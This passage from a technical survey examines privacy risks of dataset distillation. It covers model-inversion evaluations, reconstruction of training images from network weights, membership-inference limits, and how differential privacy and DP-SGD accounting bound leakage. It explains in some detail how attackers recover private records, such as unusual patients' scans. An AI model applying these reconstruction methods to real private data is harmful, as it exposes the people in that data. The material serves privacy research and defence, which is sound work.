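where $\hat x$ is the generated image, $c$ the requested class, $h$ the local network and $\tau_i$ its weights after $i$ passes through the distilled set. It is smallest when the gradient is zero, which happens when the network is already certain that the image belongs to class $c$. Nothing in the formula compares the step with the one the weights actually took. In this form, both terms push the generator towards images that the network classifies confidently, and the success measure is also a classifier's verdict.

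Huajie Chen and colleagues formally define inversion as producing images within a set distance of real records. But in their experiments, they count an image as a recovered member if a network trained on the real data classifies it correctly, so a good picture of a frog would count even if it was never in the dataset. The 0.94 success rate therefore shows that the attacker can generate typical images of a class. This is unsurprising, because a distilled set must contain what distinguishes frogs from trucks in order to train a classifier. Success was lower on harder datasets, at 0.52 to 0.63 for CIFAR-100 and 0.32 to 0.37 for Tiny ImageNet.

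They also measured the distance from each generated image to the nearest real record, which fell from 1,048 to 489 when they used both terms. But they measured it in a classifier's feature space, where images of the same class tend to lie close together. Without the same distance for new frog photographs, the number can't show that an image resembles one record in particular. They also trained their diffusion model on the 10,000 unused CIFAR-10 images and, unless they removed the private records from CINIC-10, on those records too.

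A classifier can be a misleading judge of reconstructions even when each class is one person. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) re-examined 27 combinations of attacks, networks and datasets. One attack targeted a ResNet-18 that identified celebrities. Its success rate was 91% by the usual measure, which is how often a second classifier, trained on the same photographs as the ResNet, recognises the right person. Ho and colleagues then used Gemini 2.0 to check whether each reconstruction showed the same person as four real photographs, and only 28% passed. In a test on real photographs, Gemini had accepted 94% of the true matches and 4% of the false ones.

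A search for images that a network labels as a given person often finds patterns that trigger the label without looking like that person. A second network trained on the same data for the same task tends to respond to the same patterns. Among reconstructions that failed the identity check, the second network still labeled 89% as the target person, compared with 0.94% of ordinary photographs of other people.

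The gap was much smaller for dog breeds, where success was 82% by the usual measure and 75% by the stricter one. The classes in CIFAR-10 are more like breeds than like people, so most of the generated frogs probably look like frogs. For a distilled dataset of faces, a high inversion score would need an identity check before it counted as evidence of harm.

### When exact recovery is possible

The evidence is stronger for exact recovery from a network's weights. Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reconstruction Attacks with the Neural Tangent Kernel and Dataset Distillation*, consider an attacker who has the weights from before and after training. They build on an attack by Haim and colleagues that needs only the final weights. They found that attack fragile, with more than 70% of its reconstructions of poor quality.

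When a very wide network trains slowly, its output changes almost linearly with its weights. The total change in the weights is then a weighted sum with one gradient per record:

$$\Delta\theta = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \nabla_\theta f(x_i).$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the network's output for record $i$, and $\alpha_i$ measures how much that record contributed. The attacker searches for images and coefficients that give the same sum.

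Wider networks make reconstruction easier because their extra weights can rule out more candidate records. As an invented example, suppose two private numbers are 3 and 5, and one weight stores their sum, 8. The numbers 2 and 6 have the same sum. If a second weight stores the sum of the squares, 34, it rules out 2 and 6, whose squares add up to 40. Loo and colleagues prove that in an infinitely wide network, a perfect match recovers the entire training set. The proof requires training with a squared-error loss, known starting weights, and records that all have the same length when treated as vectors.

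The experiments tested the attack on networks with two hidden layers and between 20 and 500 training images. Apart from a little noise, the best reconstructions from the widest networks looked the same as the originals. Small training sets were easier to recover, and more images could be recovered from wider networks. A network with 1,024 units per layer, trained on 200 handwritten digits, yielded about 80 good reconstructions before the quality dropped sharply.

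Loo and colleagues point out that the attack needs the network's starting weights, which an attacker usually doesn't know if the network was trained from scratch. The weights are known when someone adapts a public model to their own data. In that setting, with one to five images per class, the attack recovered some images at limited quality.

### Why unusual records come out first

The coefficient of a record equals its prediction error added up over the whole of training:

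$$\alpha_j = \int_0^\infty \big(y_j - f_t(x_j)\big)\,dt,$$

where $y_j$ is the correct label and $f_t(x_j)$ the network's output at time $t$. Suppose two records start with an error of 1. One error shrinks as $e^{-t}$ and the other ten times more slowly, as $e^{-0.1t}$. Their coefficients are 1 and 10, so the slowly learned record contributes ten times as much to the change in the weights if the gradients are of similar size. The attack can write off a record with a tiny coefficient as noise. In the experiments, larger coefficients went with smaller reconstruction errors, with correlations between −0.44 and −0.75.

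Networks are usually slow to learn outliers, such as a patient's unusual scan, so these records are the most exposed to reconstruction. Removing them doesn't solve the problem. Loo and colleagues started with 900 CIFAR-10 images and repeatedly deleted the 20 that were easiest to reconstruct. Other images then became easy to reconstruct, even though the researchers made the network narrower as the dataset shrank.

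### Distillation as reconstruction with fewer images

Loo and colleagues then used the attack to reconstruct only 20 images from a network trained on 500 images of animals and vehicles. Most were class averages, but a few were copies of training images.

They prove that for infinitely wide networks, this is a form of dataset distillation. When the attacker asks for no more images than there are records, the reconstruction loss equals

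$$\big\|y_t - K_{ts}K_{ss}^{-1}y_s\big\|^2_{K_{tt}^{-1}} + V.$$

This loss uses the same tables of similarities $K$ and the same prediction error inside the norm as KIP, but it weights the real images by the inverse of their similarity to one another, where KIP weights them equally. $V$ is never negative and penalises synthetic images that the real ones don't account for. Distilled sets made with this loss occasionally reproduced training images, while those made with ordinary KIP did not.

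The reconstructed images also worked as a distilled set. New networks trained on 20 images recovered from a single trained network classified digits as odd or even with 88.5% accuracy. Networks trained on 20 random real digits reached 73.5%, and those trained on all 500 reached 92.9%. When the task was to distinguish animals from vehicles, networks trained on recovered images reached 72.0%, barely above the 70.4% for random images.

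What an attack can reconstruct depends on the number of synthetic images relative to the number of records. With 20 images for 500 records, most of the output has to be averages of records. As the number of images approaches the number of records, the attack can return the records themselves. This could happen with a distilled set that has 50 images for a disease that only 50 patients have, even if the set is tiny compared with the whole dataset.

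The theorem assumes that the attacker holds weights trained on the real records, rather than only a published distilled set. A network trained on the distilled set could contain the same information if training on either dataset gave exactly the same result. *On the Size and Approximation Error of Distilled Sets* (2023) proves that small sets with this property exist for kernel regression with a fixed number of random features. The number of synthetic images needed grows in proportion to the number of features.

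Many different datasets can produce the same trained weights. CIFAR-10's training set has about 154 million pixel values and ResNet-18 has 11.2 million weights, so the weights alone cannot determine every record. The widest networks that Loo and colleagues attacked had about 29 million weights for the 1.5 million pixel values in 500 small colour photographs. This count is rough, and a network with too few weights to determine the whole dataset could still reveal a few unusual records.

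### Later work on reconstruction

Research since 2024 has relaxed some of these conditions. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) reconstructs training images from kernel regression without access to the model's internal parameters. KIP also uses kernel regression, so if a data holder kept a KIP set secret but let outsiders query a model fitted to it, this attack might recover the synthetic images, though not the private records behind them. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) extends recovery guarantees to finite-width networks.

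In contrast, *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) found that the success of the attack by Haim and colleagues depends strongly on what the attacker already knows about the data. Reconstructions got much worse as the attacker knew less. For a network trained on shifted CIFAR images, the better of two results showed only vague features of a few records, and the other failed entirely. Ho and colleagues saw a similar effect in model inversion. When the attacker's image generator was trained on MetFaces, a collection of faces in works of art, only 1.6% of the reconstructions showed the right person.

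However, attackers often have such knowledge. Anyone trying to reconstruct a chest X-ray knows what chest X-rays look like and can download thousands of them. A data holder can't control what attackers know, which is a reason to prefer differential privacy, because its limit on leakage holds whatever the attacker knows.

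## What epsilon and delta promise

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any output, and epsilon (ε) and delta (δ) set that limit. The guarantee applies to a process, such as a distillation method, rather than to any single distilled set.

### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. Usually this means that one contains a record the other lacks. Some researchers instead compare datasets of equal size in which one record has a different value. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so the same noise can give a larger ε under the second definition.

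A random process $M$ satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $E$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta.$$

Suppose $E$ contains every distilled set in which one of the trucks looks like a boat. If such a set appears in 1% of runs without a certain record, then at ε = 1 it can appear in at most 2.7% of runs with that record, plus δ. Either neighbour can be $D$, so the limit also applies with the two datasets swapped. The probabilities come only from randomness in the process. The condition must hold for every possible dataset, including one with a single patient who has a rare disease.

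Delta allows for rare failures. A process that publishes each record with probability δ, and does nothing else, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With 50,000 records and a δ of $10^{-5}$, it would expose at least one record in about two out of five runs. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020) point out in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* that researchers therefore usually choose a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records. The calculations below use δ = $10^{-5}$.

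### Why ordinary distillation does not qualify

Suppose a data holder fixes everything random about a distillation run, including the starting images, the order of the batches and the weights of the networks. Dataset $D$ then always gives the same distilled set $S$. If removing one record changes even a single pixel, the neighbour $D'$ never gives $S$. Let $E$ contain only $S$, and the definition becomes

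$$1 \le e^{\varepsilon} \times 0 + \delta.$$

If a process without randomness gives different outputs on two datasets that differ in one record, no finite ε satisfies the definition unless δ is 1, and with δ = 1 the definition rules out nothing. With δ below 1, such a process can therefore meet the definition only if it gives the same output for every dataset, which would make it useless. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) describes a corresponding attack, in which the attacker knows all the records except one and has two candidates for the last. The attacker runs the training on both versions and checks which result matches the published one.

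Random starting images don't solve the problem. In the simplified form of distribution matching that Dong and colleagues analysed, the synthetic images end with exactly the same mean as the records, wherever they start. If $E$ contains all distilled sets with the full dataset's mean, its probability is 1 for the full dataset and 0 if removing a record changes the mean.

Practical methods use non-linear networks, so they leave no such exact fingerprint, and their randomness blurs the result. But no calculation shows how much protection the blur gives, and it gave none when Carlini, Feldman and Nasr tested a class with only one or two real images. Randomness also gives no protection if the attacker can reproduce it, for example because the data holder published code with a fixed random seed.

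### Limits on membership inference

Any membership attack sorts the possible outputs into those that make the attacker answer "member" and those that don't. Let $E$ be the outputs that lead to "member", $D$ a dataset with the record and $D'$ the same dataset without it. The probability of $E$ under $D$ is then the true positive rate (TPR), and its probability under $D'$ is the false positive rate (FPR). The definition gives

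$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta.$$

The same argument applies to the answer "non-member", with the two datasets swapped:

$$1 - \text{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,(1 - \text{TPR}) + \delta.$$

Humphries and colleagues add the two inequalities and solve for the attack advantage, TPR minus FPR:

$$\text{advantage} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}.$$

Earlier limits were looser. Yeom and colleagues proved that the advantage is at most $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$, which is 172% at ε = 1 and so rules nothing out, since an advantage cannot exceed 100%. *That which we call private* (2019) lowered the limit at ε = 1 to 63%, and the formula above gives 46%. That formula cannot be tightened in general, because some cases reach it, as *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes. For example, a process that reports whether a person is in the dataset,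 with a 73% chance of being correct, satisfies the definition with ε = 1. An attacker who believes the report has an advantage of 46%.

The table applies these inequalities at δ = $10^{-5}$.

| ε | Highest advantage | $e^{\varepsilon}$ × FPR + δ, at 0.1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.2% | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 0.74% | 0.74% |
| 8 | 99.93% | 298% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 2,203% | 99.995% |

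At ε = 1, an attacker with a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% can find at most 0.27% of members, compared with 0.1% by guessing. At ε = 8, the inequality for "member" answers sets no limit, because multiplying the FPR by $e^8$, or 2,981, gives more than 100%. The inequality for "non-member" answers still applies, but it only limits the attacker to finding 99.97% of members.

The limit on the advantage can overstate the risk to any one person. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) gives the highest possible advantage at each FPR. At ε = 1, an attacker can reach the 46% limit only by accepting an FPR of 27%. At an FPR of 0.1%, the advantage is at most 0.17 percentage points.

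In the town where 1,000 of 100,000 people are in a clinic's dataset, about 1% of people flagged at random would be patients. Ignoring δ, at most 2.7% of the people an attacker flags can be patients at ε = 1, and at most 97% at ε = 8.

These limits apply to telling apart two datasets that differ in one record. If all the members come from one hospital and all the non-members from another, an attacker can tell members from non-members by learning what the first hospital's patients have in common. Humphries and colleagues show that attacks can then exceed the limit without violating the definition of differential privacy.

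### Why large values still resist known attacks

Companies often deploy systems with an ε of 7 or more. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, call the theoretical guarantee at such values essentially vacuous. At ε = 7, an attacker who starts with even odds on whether a record was in the training data could be right 99.9% of the time. Yet the attacks researchers have tried usually do little better than guessing.

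Lowy and colleagues give two explanations. The definition protects against an attacker who knows every record but one, and real attackers rarely know that much. It also covers the worst possible dataset, and most datasets are easier to protect. To measure both effects, they model an attacker who knows only that the private dataset is a random half of some larger group. They study the exponential mechanism, which picks an output at random, favouring those with a low loss. For some groups, a mechanism with an ε of 7.5 protected against this attacker as well as an ε of 0.1, so the attacker could be right at most 52.5% of the time.

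In their simulations, protection was strongest when the records resembled one another and weakened as the records spread out and outliers appeared, so an unusual patient benefits least. Lowy and colleagues also prove that some processes protect well against their less informed attacker but don't satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε, so resistance to realistic attackers can't replace the guarantee.

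Another explanation is that a single pair of ε and δ can poorly summarize the added noise. The US Census Bureau reported an ε of 19.61, at a δ of $10^{-10}$, for the population counts it published from the 2020 census. By the formulas above, that pair excludes almost no attack. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, used the more detailed guarantee behind it. At an FPR of 1%, that guarantee still allows a TPR of 70%, the same as an ε of 4.25 with no δ, but the reported pair allows nearly 100%.

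A tighter calculation of this kind is a proof, while a failed attack is only evidence, because a better attack, or one aimed at a more exposed record, might succeed. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that data holders may use the label "differentially private" to imply protection that large values of ε don't provide. It cites Dwork, who helped invent differential privacy, for the view that reasoning about what the definition means "becomes unsound when ε is large".

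### Limits on reconstruction

Reconstruction is harder than membership inference, so a weaker guarantee can prevent it. Balle and colleagues studied an attacker who knows all of a dataset except one image and has the weights of a network trained on all of it. The attacker trains many similar networks, each with a different known image in place of the missing one, then trains another network to infer the image from the weights. The attack recovered recognisable digits and CIFAR-10 photographs from small classifiers. It failed against digit classifiers trained with differential privacy, even at values of ε too large to protect against membership inference.

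They also proved a limit. Let $\kappa$ be the chance that the attacker's best guess is right before seeing any output. If the process never used the record, its output can't help, and the chance stays at $\kappa$ or below. Using the record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so with δ = 0

$$\text{chance of reconstruction} \le \kappa\, e^{\varepsilon}.$$

A positive δ raises the limit by δ. Here "reconstruction" means any outcome the data holder wants to prevent, such as recovering an image to within a certain error or reading one detail in it.

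*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) gives the example of a photographed car whose licence plate has four digits. An attacker who knows nothing else has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing them. At ε = 4, the output can raise this chance to at most 0.55%, even though the limit on membership advantage is 96%, which is too high to be useful. At ε = 8, the odds can rise by a factor of up to 2,981. That is enough to make a coin toss nearly certain, but it still limits the attacker's chance to 30% for the plate and 0.3% for a secret with a million equally likely values.

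The protection weakens as the attacker learns more. An attacker who has narrowed the plate down to two possibilities faces the same kind of choice as in membership inference. With ten candidates, the bound $\kappa e^{\varepsilon}$ passes 100% at an ε of about 2.3.

Hayes and colleagues therefore used the noise itself to calculate the limit on an attacker's chance of picking the right record from ten candidates. For DP-SGD with 100 training steps, ε = 4 and δ = $10^{-5}$, the limit was about 20% if each step used a record with a probability of 1%, and about 35% if that probability was 99%. Their best attack reached about 15% and 32%, so the limits are close to what an attacker can achieve. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, and the general formulas with ε = 4 would allow 98%. Two training runs with the same ε and δ can thus have quite different risks of reconstruction.

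*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to other processes, and to attackers trying to single out a person or infer one attribute. For the state-level 2020 census data, with ε = 10.6, an attacker could gain more than 99 percentage points over the best guess made without the data under a standard analysis. The paper's analysis lowers that limit to 52 points.

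They also report a limit below 0.001 points for inferring a disease that affects one person in 10,000, but that figure is less reassuring than it looks because always guessing "healthy" is right 99.99% of the time. Even publishing everyone's diagnosis would improve on that by only 0.01 points. A patient with the disease would care much more about how often the attacker correctly guesses "ill". Kulynych and colleagues warn that a badly chosen baseline can make a release look safer than it is.

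### Adding noise to a class average

The Gaussian mechanism is the standard way to publish a list of numbers with differential privacy. It adds random noise from a normal distribution to each number. In distribution matching, the natural thing to protect is the average feature vector of a class, and the calculation takes five steps:

1. Choose a network without looking at the private data, for example one with random weights, and pass each of the class's images through it to get a feature vector $v$.
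2. Clip each vector to a maximum length $C$, replacing $v$ with $v \cdot \min(1, C/\|v\|)$. With $C = 1$, the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Add up the clipped vectors and divide by a fixed number $n$, here the publicly known size of the class.
4. Work out the sensitivity $\Delta$, the most that one record can change the result. Adding or removing a record changes the sum by a vector no longer than $C$, so $\Delta = C/n$. If neighbours differ by swapping a record, $\Delta = 2C/n$.
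5. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the average.

Without clipping, one record with very large features could move the average by any amount, and no fixed level of noise would hide its effect.

The ratio of $\sigma$ to $\Delta$ determines the guarantee. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, proved that the result satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy exactly when

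$$\Phi\Big(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma} - \frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{\Delta}\Big) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\Big(-\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma} - \frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{\Delta}\Big) \le \delta,$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $t$. With $\sigma = 3.73\,\Delta$ and ε = 1, the two terms are 0.0001616 and 0.0001516. The difference is 0.00001, so noise of about 3.73 times the sensitivity gives ε = 1 at δ = $10^{-5}$.

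An older formula, $\sigma = \Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\varepsilon$, gives noise of 4.84 times the sensitivity, 30% more than necessary. Its proof covers only ε below 1. At ε = 10 it would give 0.48 times the sensitivity, slightly less than the 0.50 required.

For this mechanism, Terada and colleagues give the exact limit on any membership attack:

$$\text{TPR} \le \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}) + \Delta/\sigma\big).$$

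Kulynych and colleagues showed that replacing the FPR with $\kappa$ gives a limit on reconstruction. The table lists the noise that each ε requires at δ = $10^{-5}$ and the resulting limits for a single noisy average.

| ε | Noise $\sigma$, as a multiple of $\Delta$ | Highest advantage | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest chance of reading a four-digit plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.73 | 10.7% | 0.24% | 0.03% |
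| 2 | 1.99 | 19.8% | 0.48% | 0.06% |
| 8 | 0.60 | 59.5% | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 68.3% | 13.8% | 4.3% |

At ε = 8, the general formulas allow an attacker to find up to 99.97% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. With Gaussian noise at the same ε, the proven limit for every record and every attack is 7.7%, which partly explains why large ε values protect better than the general formulas suggest. That limit is still 77 times what guessing would achieve.

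The noise defeats the subtraction attack on averages. In the earlier example, the records are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, with $C = 10$ and $n = 5$, so the sensitivity is 2. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 7.5. An attacker who knows the first four records multiplies the published average by 5 and subtracts their sum, 20. This also multiplies the noise by 5, so the estimate of the last record is typically off by about 37.

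In a class of 5,000 records, the noise on the average is a thousand times smaller, at 0.0075. But the attacker has to multiply by 5,000, so the estimate is off by 37 again. A larger class makes the average more accurate without making any record easier to recover.

The noise distorts small classes most. If each feature vector has 2,048 numbers and $C = 1$, the average has a length of at most 1. At ε = 1, the noise added to the average has a total length of about 0.03 for a class of 5,000. For a class of 50, such as patients with a rare disease, it is about 3.4, more than three times as long as the average itself.

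### Reusing a private signal

Anyone can compute anything from a differentially private output without weakening the guarantee, as long as the computation doesn't use the private records again. This rule, called post-processing, follows from the definition. Let $g$ be any function of the output. Then $g(M(D))$ falls in a set $E$ exactly when $M(D)$ falls in the set of outputs that $g$ maps into $E$. The definition already limits the probability of that set, so the same ε and δ apply to $g(M(D))$.

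Suppose a data holder has computed a noisy average for each class. They can adjust the synthetic images for a million steps to match those averages, restart the images from different noise, or make distilled sets with 10 and with 50 images per class. They can publish all the results and the averages under the same guarantee, which also covers any network later trained on those sets. The guarantee therefore holds against an attacker who has the synthetic images as well as one who can only query a model.

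Zheng and colleagues build their method on this rule. In earlier methods, each step of adjusting the images needed a new noisy signal from the private data, so a longer optimisation meant more noise. Zheng and colleagues instead collect a fixed number of noisy signals first and store each one with the random network and image alterations that produced it. They then optimise the images against the stored signals for as long as they like.

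*DP-GENG* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a privately trained image generator in a similar way. The generator's images serve as the starting points of the distilled set and train the networks that extract features, and neither use adds to the privacy loss.

Post-processing can also remove some of the noise. Balle and Wang suggest shrinking the noisy numbers towards zero when the noise is large compared with the plausible size of the signal. For the class of 50 patients, assuming the true average has a length of about 1, the best such correction would keep only 8% of each noisy number. The expected squared error would fall from about 11 to 0.92, but publishing only zeros would give an error of 1, so the corrected numbers would contain almost no information about the patients' average.

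The rule no longer applies if the private data enter by another route. If the optimisation starts from real records, or uses soft labels from a network trained on them without noise, the noise in the averages does not prevent leaks by those routes. Each new average computed from the records also weakens the privacy guarantee, even with fresh noise, and a distillation method may need thousands of them.

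## How DP-SGD works, step by step

Training a neural network also takes thousands of computations on the private records. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) adds noise to each computation and tracks their total leakage. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues gave the method its present form in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), and several private distillation methods reuse its steps.

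### The algorithm

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent picks a batch of records, averages their gradients and moves the network's weights a small distance in the opposite direction. DP-SGD needs a few extra settings: a sampling rate $q$, a clipping norm $C$, a noise multiplier $\sigma$ and a fixed number of steps $T$. With $N$ records, the expected batch size is $L = qN$. Each step goes as follows:

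1. Go through all the records and put each one into the batch with probability $q$, independently of the others.
2. Compute a separate gradient for every record in the batch.
3. Shorten any gradient longer than $C$ to length $C$, keeping its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every number in the sum.
6. Divide by the expected batch size $L$.
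7. Multiply by the learning rate $\eta$ and subtract the result from the weights.

As a formula, with $g_i$ for the gradient of record $i$,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{L}\Big(\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} g_i \min\big(1, \tfrac{C}{\|g_i\|}\big) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\Big).$$

After the last step, a privacy accountant works out ε from $q$, $\sigma$, $T$ and the chosen δ.

### One step by hand

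In this example, a network has two weights, currently (0.50, 0.20). The expected batch size is 3, $C = 2$, $\sigma = 1$ and the learning rate is 0.1. The draw happens to pick three records.

| Record | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| 2 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| 3 | (6, −8) | 10 | (1.2, −1.6) |
| Sum | (6.6, −5.6) | | (1.8, 0.8) |

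The noise has a standard deviation of 2. If it comes out as (0.6, −1.4), the noisy sum is (2.4, −0.6). Dividing by 3 gives (0.8, −0.2), and the new weights are (0.42, 0.22).

Suppose an attacker sees the noisy sum, knows that records 1 and 2 were in the batch, and wants to know whether record 3 was too. The clipped sum is (1.8, 0.8) with record 3 and would have been (0.6, 2.4) without it. The noisy sum is closer to (1.8, 0.8). Under the normal distribution, it is about 3.5 times as likely with record 3 as without it, which is only weak evidence that record 3 was in the batch.

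Without clipping, the same noise would have given (7.2, −7.0), which is about 11 million times as likely with record 3 as without it. Without noise, the attacker could compare the sum with (1.8, 0.8) and (0.6, 2.4) and know for certain whether record 3 was included.

DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for each record so that clipping can cap each record's influence. Ordinary training software adds the gradients together immediately, and many people clip the batch average to keep training stable. That caps the length of the average at $C$, but one record with a huge gradient could still reverse the average's direction, a change of up to $2C$. With separate clipping, one record changes the average by at most $C/L$. For a batch of 500, clipping only the average would require 1,000 times as much noise for the same guarantee.

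Dividing by the expected batch size also protects privacy. If the program divided by the actual number of records drawn, removing one record would also rescale all the other gradients and the noise, so the cap of $C/L$ would no longer hold.

The update in step 7 is post-processing, so data holders can replace it with a more complex rule, such as one that averages recent updates. The guarantee covers the weights after every step, so it holds even against an attacker who has seen all of them.

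### Why random sampling helps

A step cannot leak anything about a record that isn't in its batch. The attacker doesn't know which records the draw picked, so any output could also have come from a batch without the record. Let $P_0$ be the probability of an output when the record is not in the batch and $P_1$ the probability when it is. With the record in the dataset, the probability is

$$(1-q)\,P_0 + q\,P_1.$$

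If the noise alone guarantees $P_1 \le e^{\varepsilon_0} P_0 + \delta_0$, this is at most $(1 + q(e^{\varepsilon_0} - 1))\,P_0 + q\delta_0$. Sampling therefore improves the guarantee of a step to

$$\varepsilon = \ln\big(1 + q(e^{\varepsilon_0} - 1)\big), \qquad \delta = q\,\delta_0.$$

With a sampling rate of 1%, an $\varepsilon_0$ of 1 falls to 0.017. An $\varepsilon_0$ of 5 falls only to 0.91, because when the noise is small, the few steps that use a record still reveal its presence. In the example, a 1% chance of entering the batch would reduce the attacker's ratio from 3.5 to 1.025.

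Random sampling greatly reduces ε over a whole training run. Suppose a network trains for 100 passes through the data with $\sigma = 4$. If everyone knows which batch holds which record, each record takes part in 100 known steps, and ε is about 13 at δ = $10^{-5}$. With random sampling at 1% for 10,000 steps, each record still takes part about 100 times, but ε is about 0.95. The lower figure doesn't apply to programs that shuffle the records and cut them into equal batches.

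### Why many steps add up

The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the record to its probability without it. In the hand calculation, the ratio was 3.5 and the loss was 1.24. Each step draws fresh noise, so the ratios of successive steps multiply and their losses add.

The oldest rule, simple composition, adds the ε of every step and the δ of every step. This assumes the worst case each time, but the noise sometimes makes a step's output more likely without the record than with it, which gives a negative privacy loss. With a 1% sampling rate and $\sigma = 4$, the loss from one step is typically about 0.0025, positive or negative. Over 10,000 steps, these losses would total 25 if they all had the same sign, but most of them cancel and the total is typically about 0.25.

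Advanced composition takes some of this cancellation into account. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, give it for $k$ steps that each satisfy (ε, δ):

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')} + k\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon} - 1), \qquad \delta_{\text{total}} = k\delta + \delta'.$$

The main term grows with the square root of the number of steps. The rule works for any private process, so it doesn't use the shape of the noise. Modern accountants give tighter bounds by using the fact that the noise is normally distributed.

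### The accountants

The moments accountant, which Abadi and colleagues introduced, tracks averages of the privacy loss that give extra weight to large losses. Rényi differential privacy, from 2017, expresses the same idea with the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ between the outputs with the record ($P$) and without it ($Q$):

$$D_\alpha(P\|Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\ln \mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\Big(\frac{P}{Q}\Big)^{\alpha}\Big].$$

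The higher the order, the more the rare, very revealing outputs count. These divergences add exactly from step to step. At the end, the accountant converts the total $R_\alpha$ into ε,

$$\varepsilon = R_\alpha + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha - 1},$$

and keeps the order that gives the smallest value. Every order gives a valid upper limit, so this accountant can overstate ε but cannot understate it.

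Some of the overstatement comes from the conversion. *A Better Bound Gives a Hundred Rounds* (Asoodeh, Liao and colleagues, 2020) derives the best possible conversion, which in its examples allows about 100 more training steps, and often hundreds, for the same ε and δ.

Gaussian differential privacy takes a different route. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many small independent losses is close to a normal distribution. The whole training run then leaks about as much as a single noisy average whose sensitivity is $\mu$ times the standard deviation of the noise, with

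$$\mu = q\sqrt{T\,(e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1)}.$$

The formula for the Gaussian mechanism turns $\mu$ into ε and δ. Shi and colleagues use this approximation for the feature-matching part of DP-GENG, their private distillation method.

This approximation can understate ε. Gopi and colleagues show a case with a sampling rate of 0.1%, $\sigma = 0.8$ and $\delta = 10^{-7}$, in which its estimate of ε is much too low and the Rényi accountant's is much too high. After 1,000 steps, the approximation gives an ε of about 0.27, while direct calculation gives about 0.7. A record takes part only about once in those 1,000 steps, and the noise is then smaller than its clipped gradient. Its total privacy loss therefore depends on one or two rare, large leaks and doesn't follow a normal distribution. When δ is as small as $10^{-7}$, ε depends heavily on such rare events. The approximation improves with more steps,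 but users can't tell from the formula when there are too few.

Numerical accountants calculate the distribution of the total loss directly. They work out the distribution for one step, round it to a fine grid, and combine it with itself $T$ times using the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to find the distribution of a sum. If $Y$ is the total loss, then

$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ 1 - e^{\varepsilon - Y})\big].$$

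Rounding introduces an error, which Gopi and colleagues reduce by shifting each rounded distribution so that its mean stays correct. They also prove limits on the remaining error. Their program returns an upper and a lower value for ε that are nearly equal, and only the upper one is a guarantee. When the same step is repeated many times, the computing time grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

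### Ten thousand steps

Abadi and colleagues illustrate their accountant with a sampling rate of 1%, $\sigma = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. After 10,000 steps, or 100 passes through the data, they report an $\varepsilon$ of 1.26, compared with 9.34 under advanced composition.

The 1.26 is easy to check. For a low sampling rate, the Rényi divergence of one step is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha\, q^2\,(e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1),$$

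which is 0.0000032 times $\alpha$ here. At $\alpha = 20$, which is close to the best order, 10,000 steps add up to 0.65 with the small correction terms included. The conversion adds $11.51/19 = 0.61$, and the total is 1.26.

The 9.34 is less reliable. Advanced composition gives 9.35 if we use the older formula for Gaussian noise, split δ equally between its two parts, and assume that a 1% sampling rate divides ε by exactly 100. That assumption is accurate only for small ε, and here a single step without sampling has an ε above 1. With the exact formulas for noise and sampling, advanced composition gives about 17, so the 2016 comparison made the older rule look better than it is.

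| Accounting method | ε at δ = $10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|
| Simple composition | about 220 |
| Advanced composition, exact formulas | about 17 |
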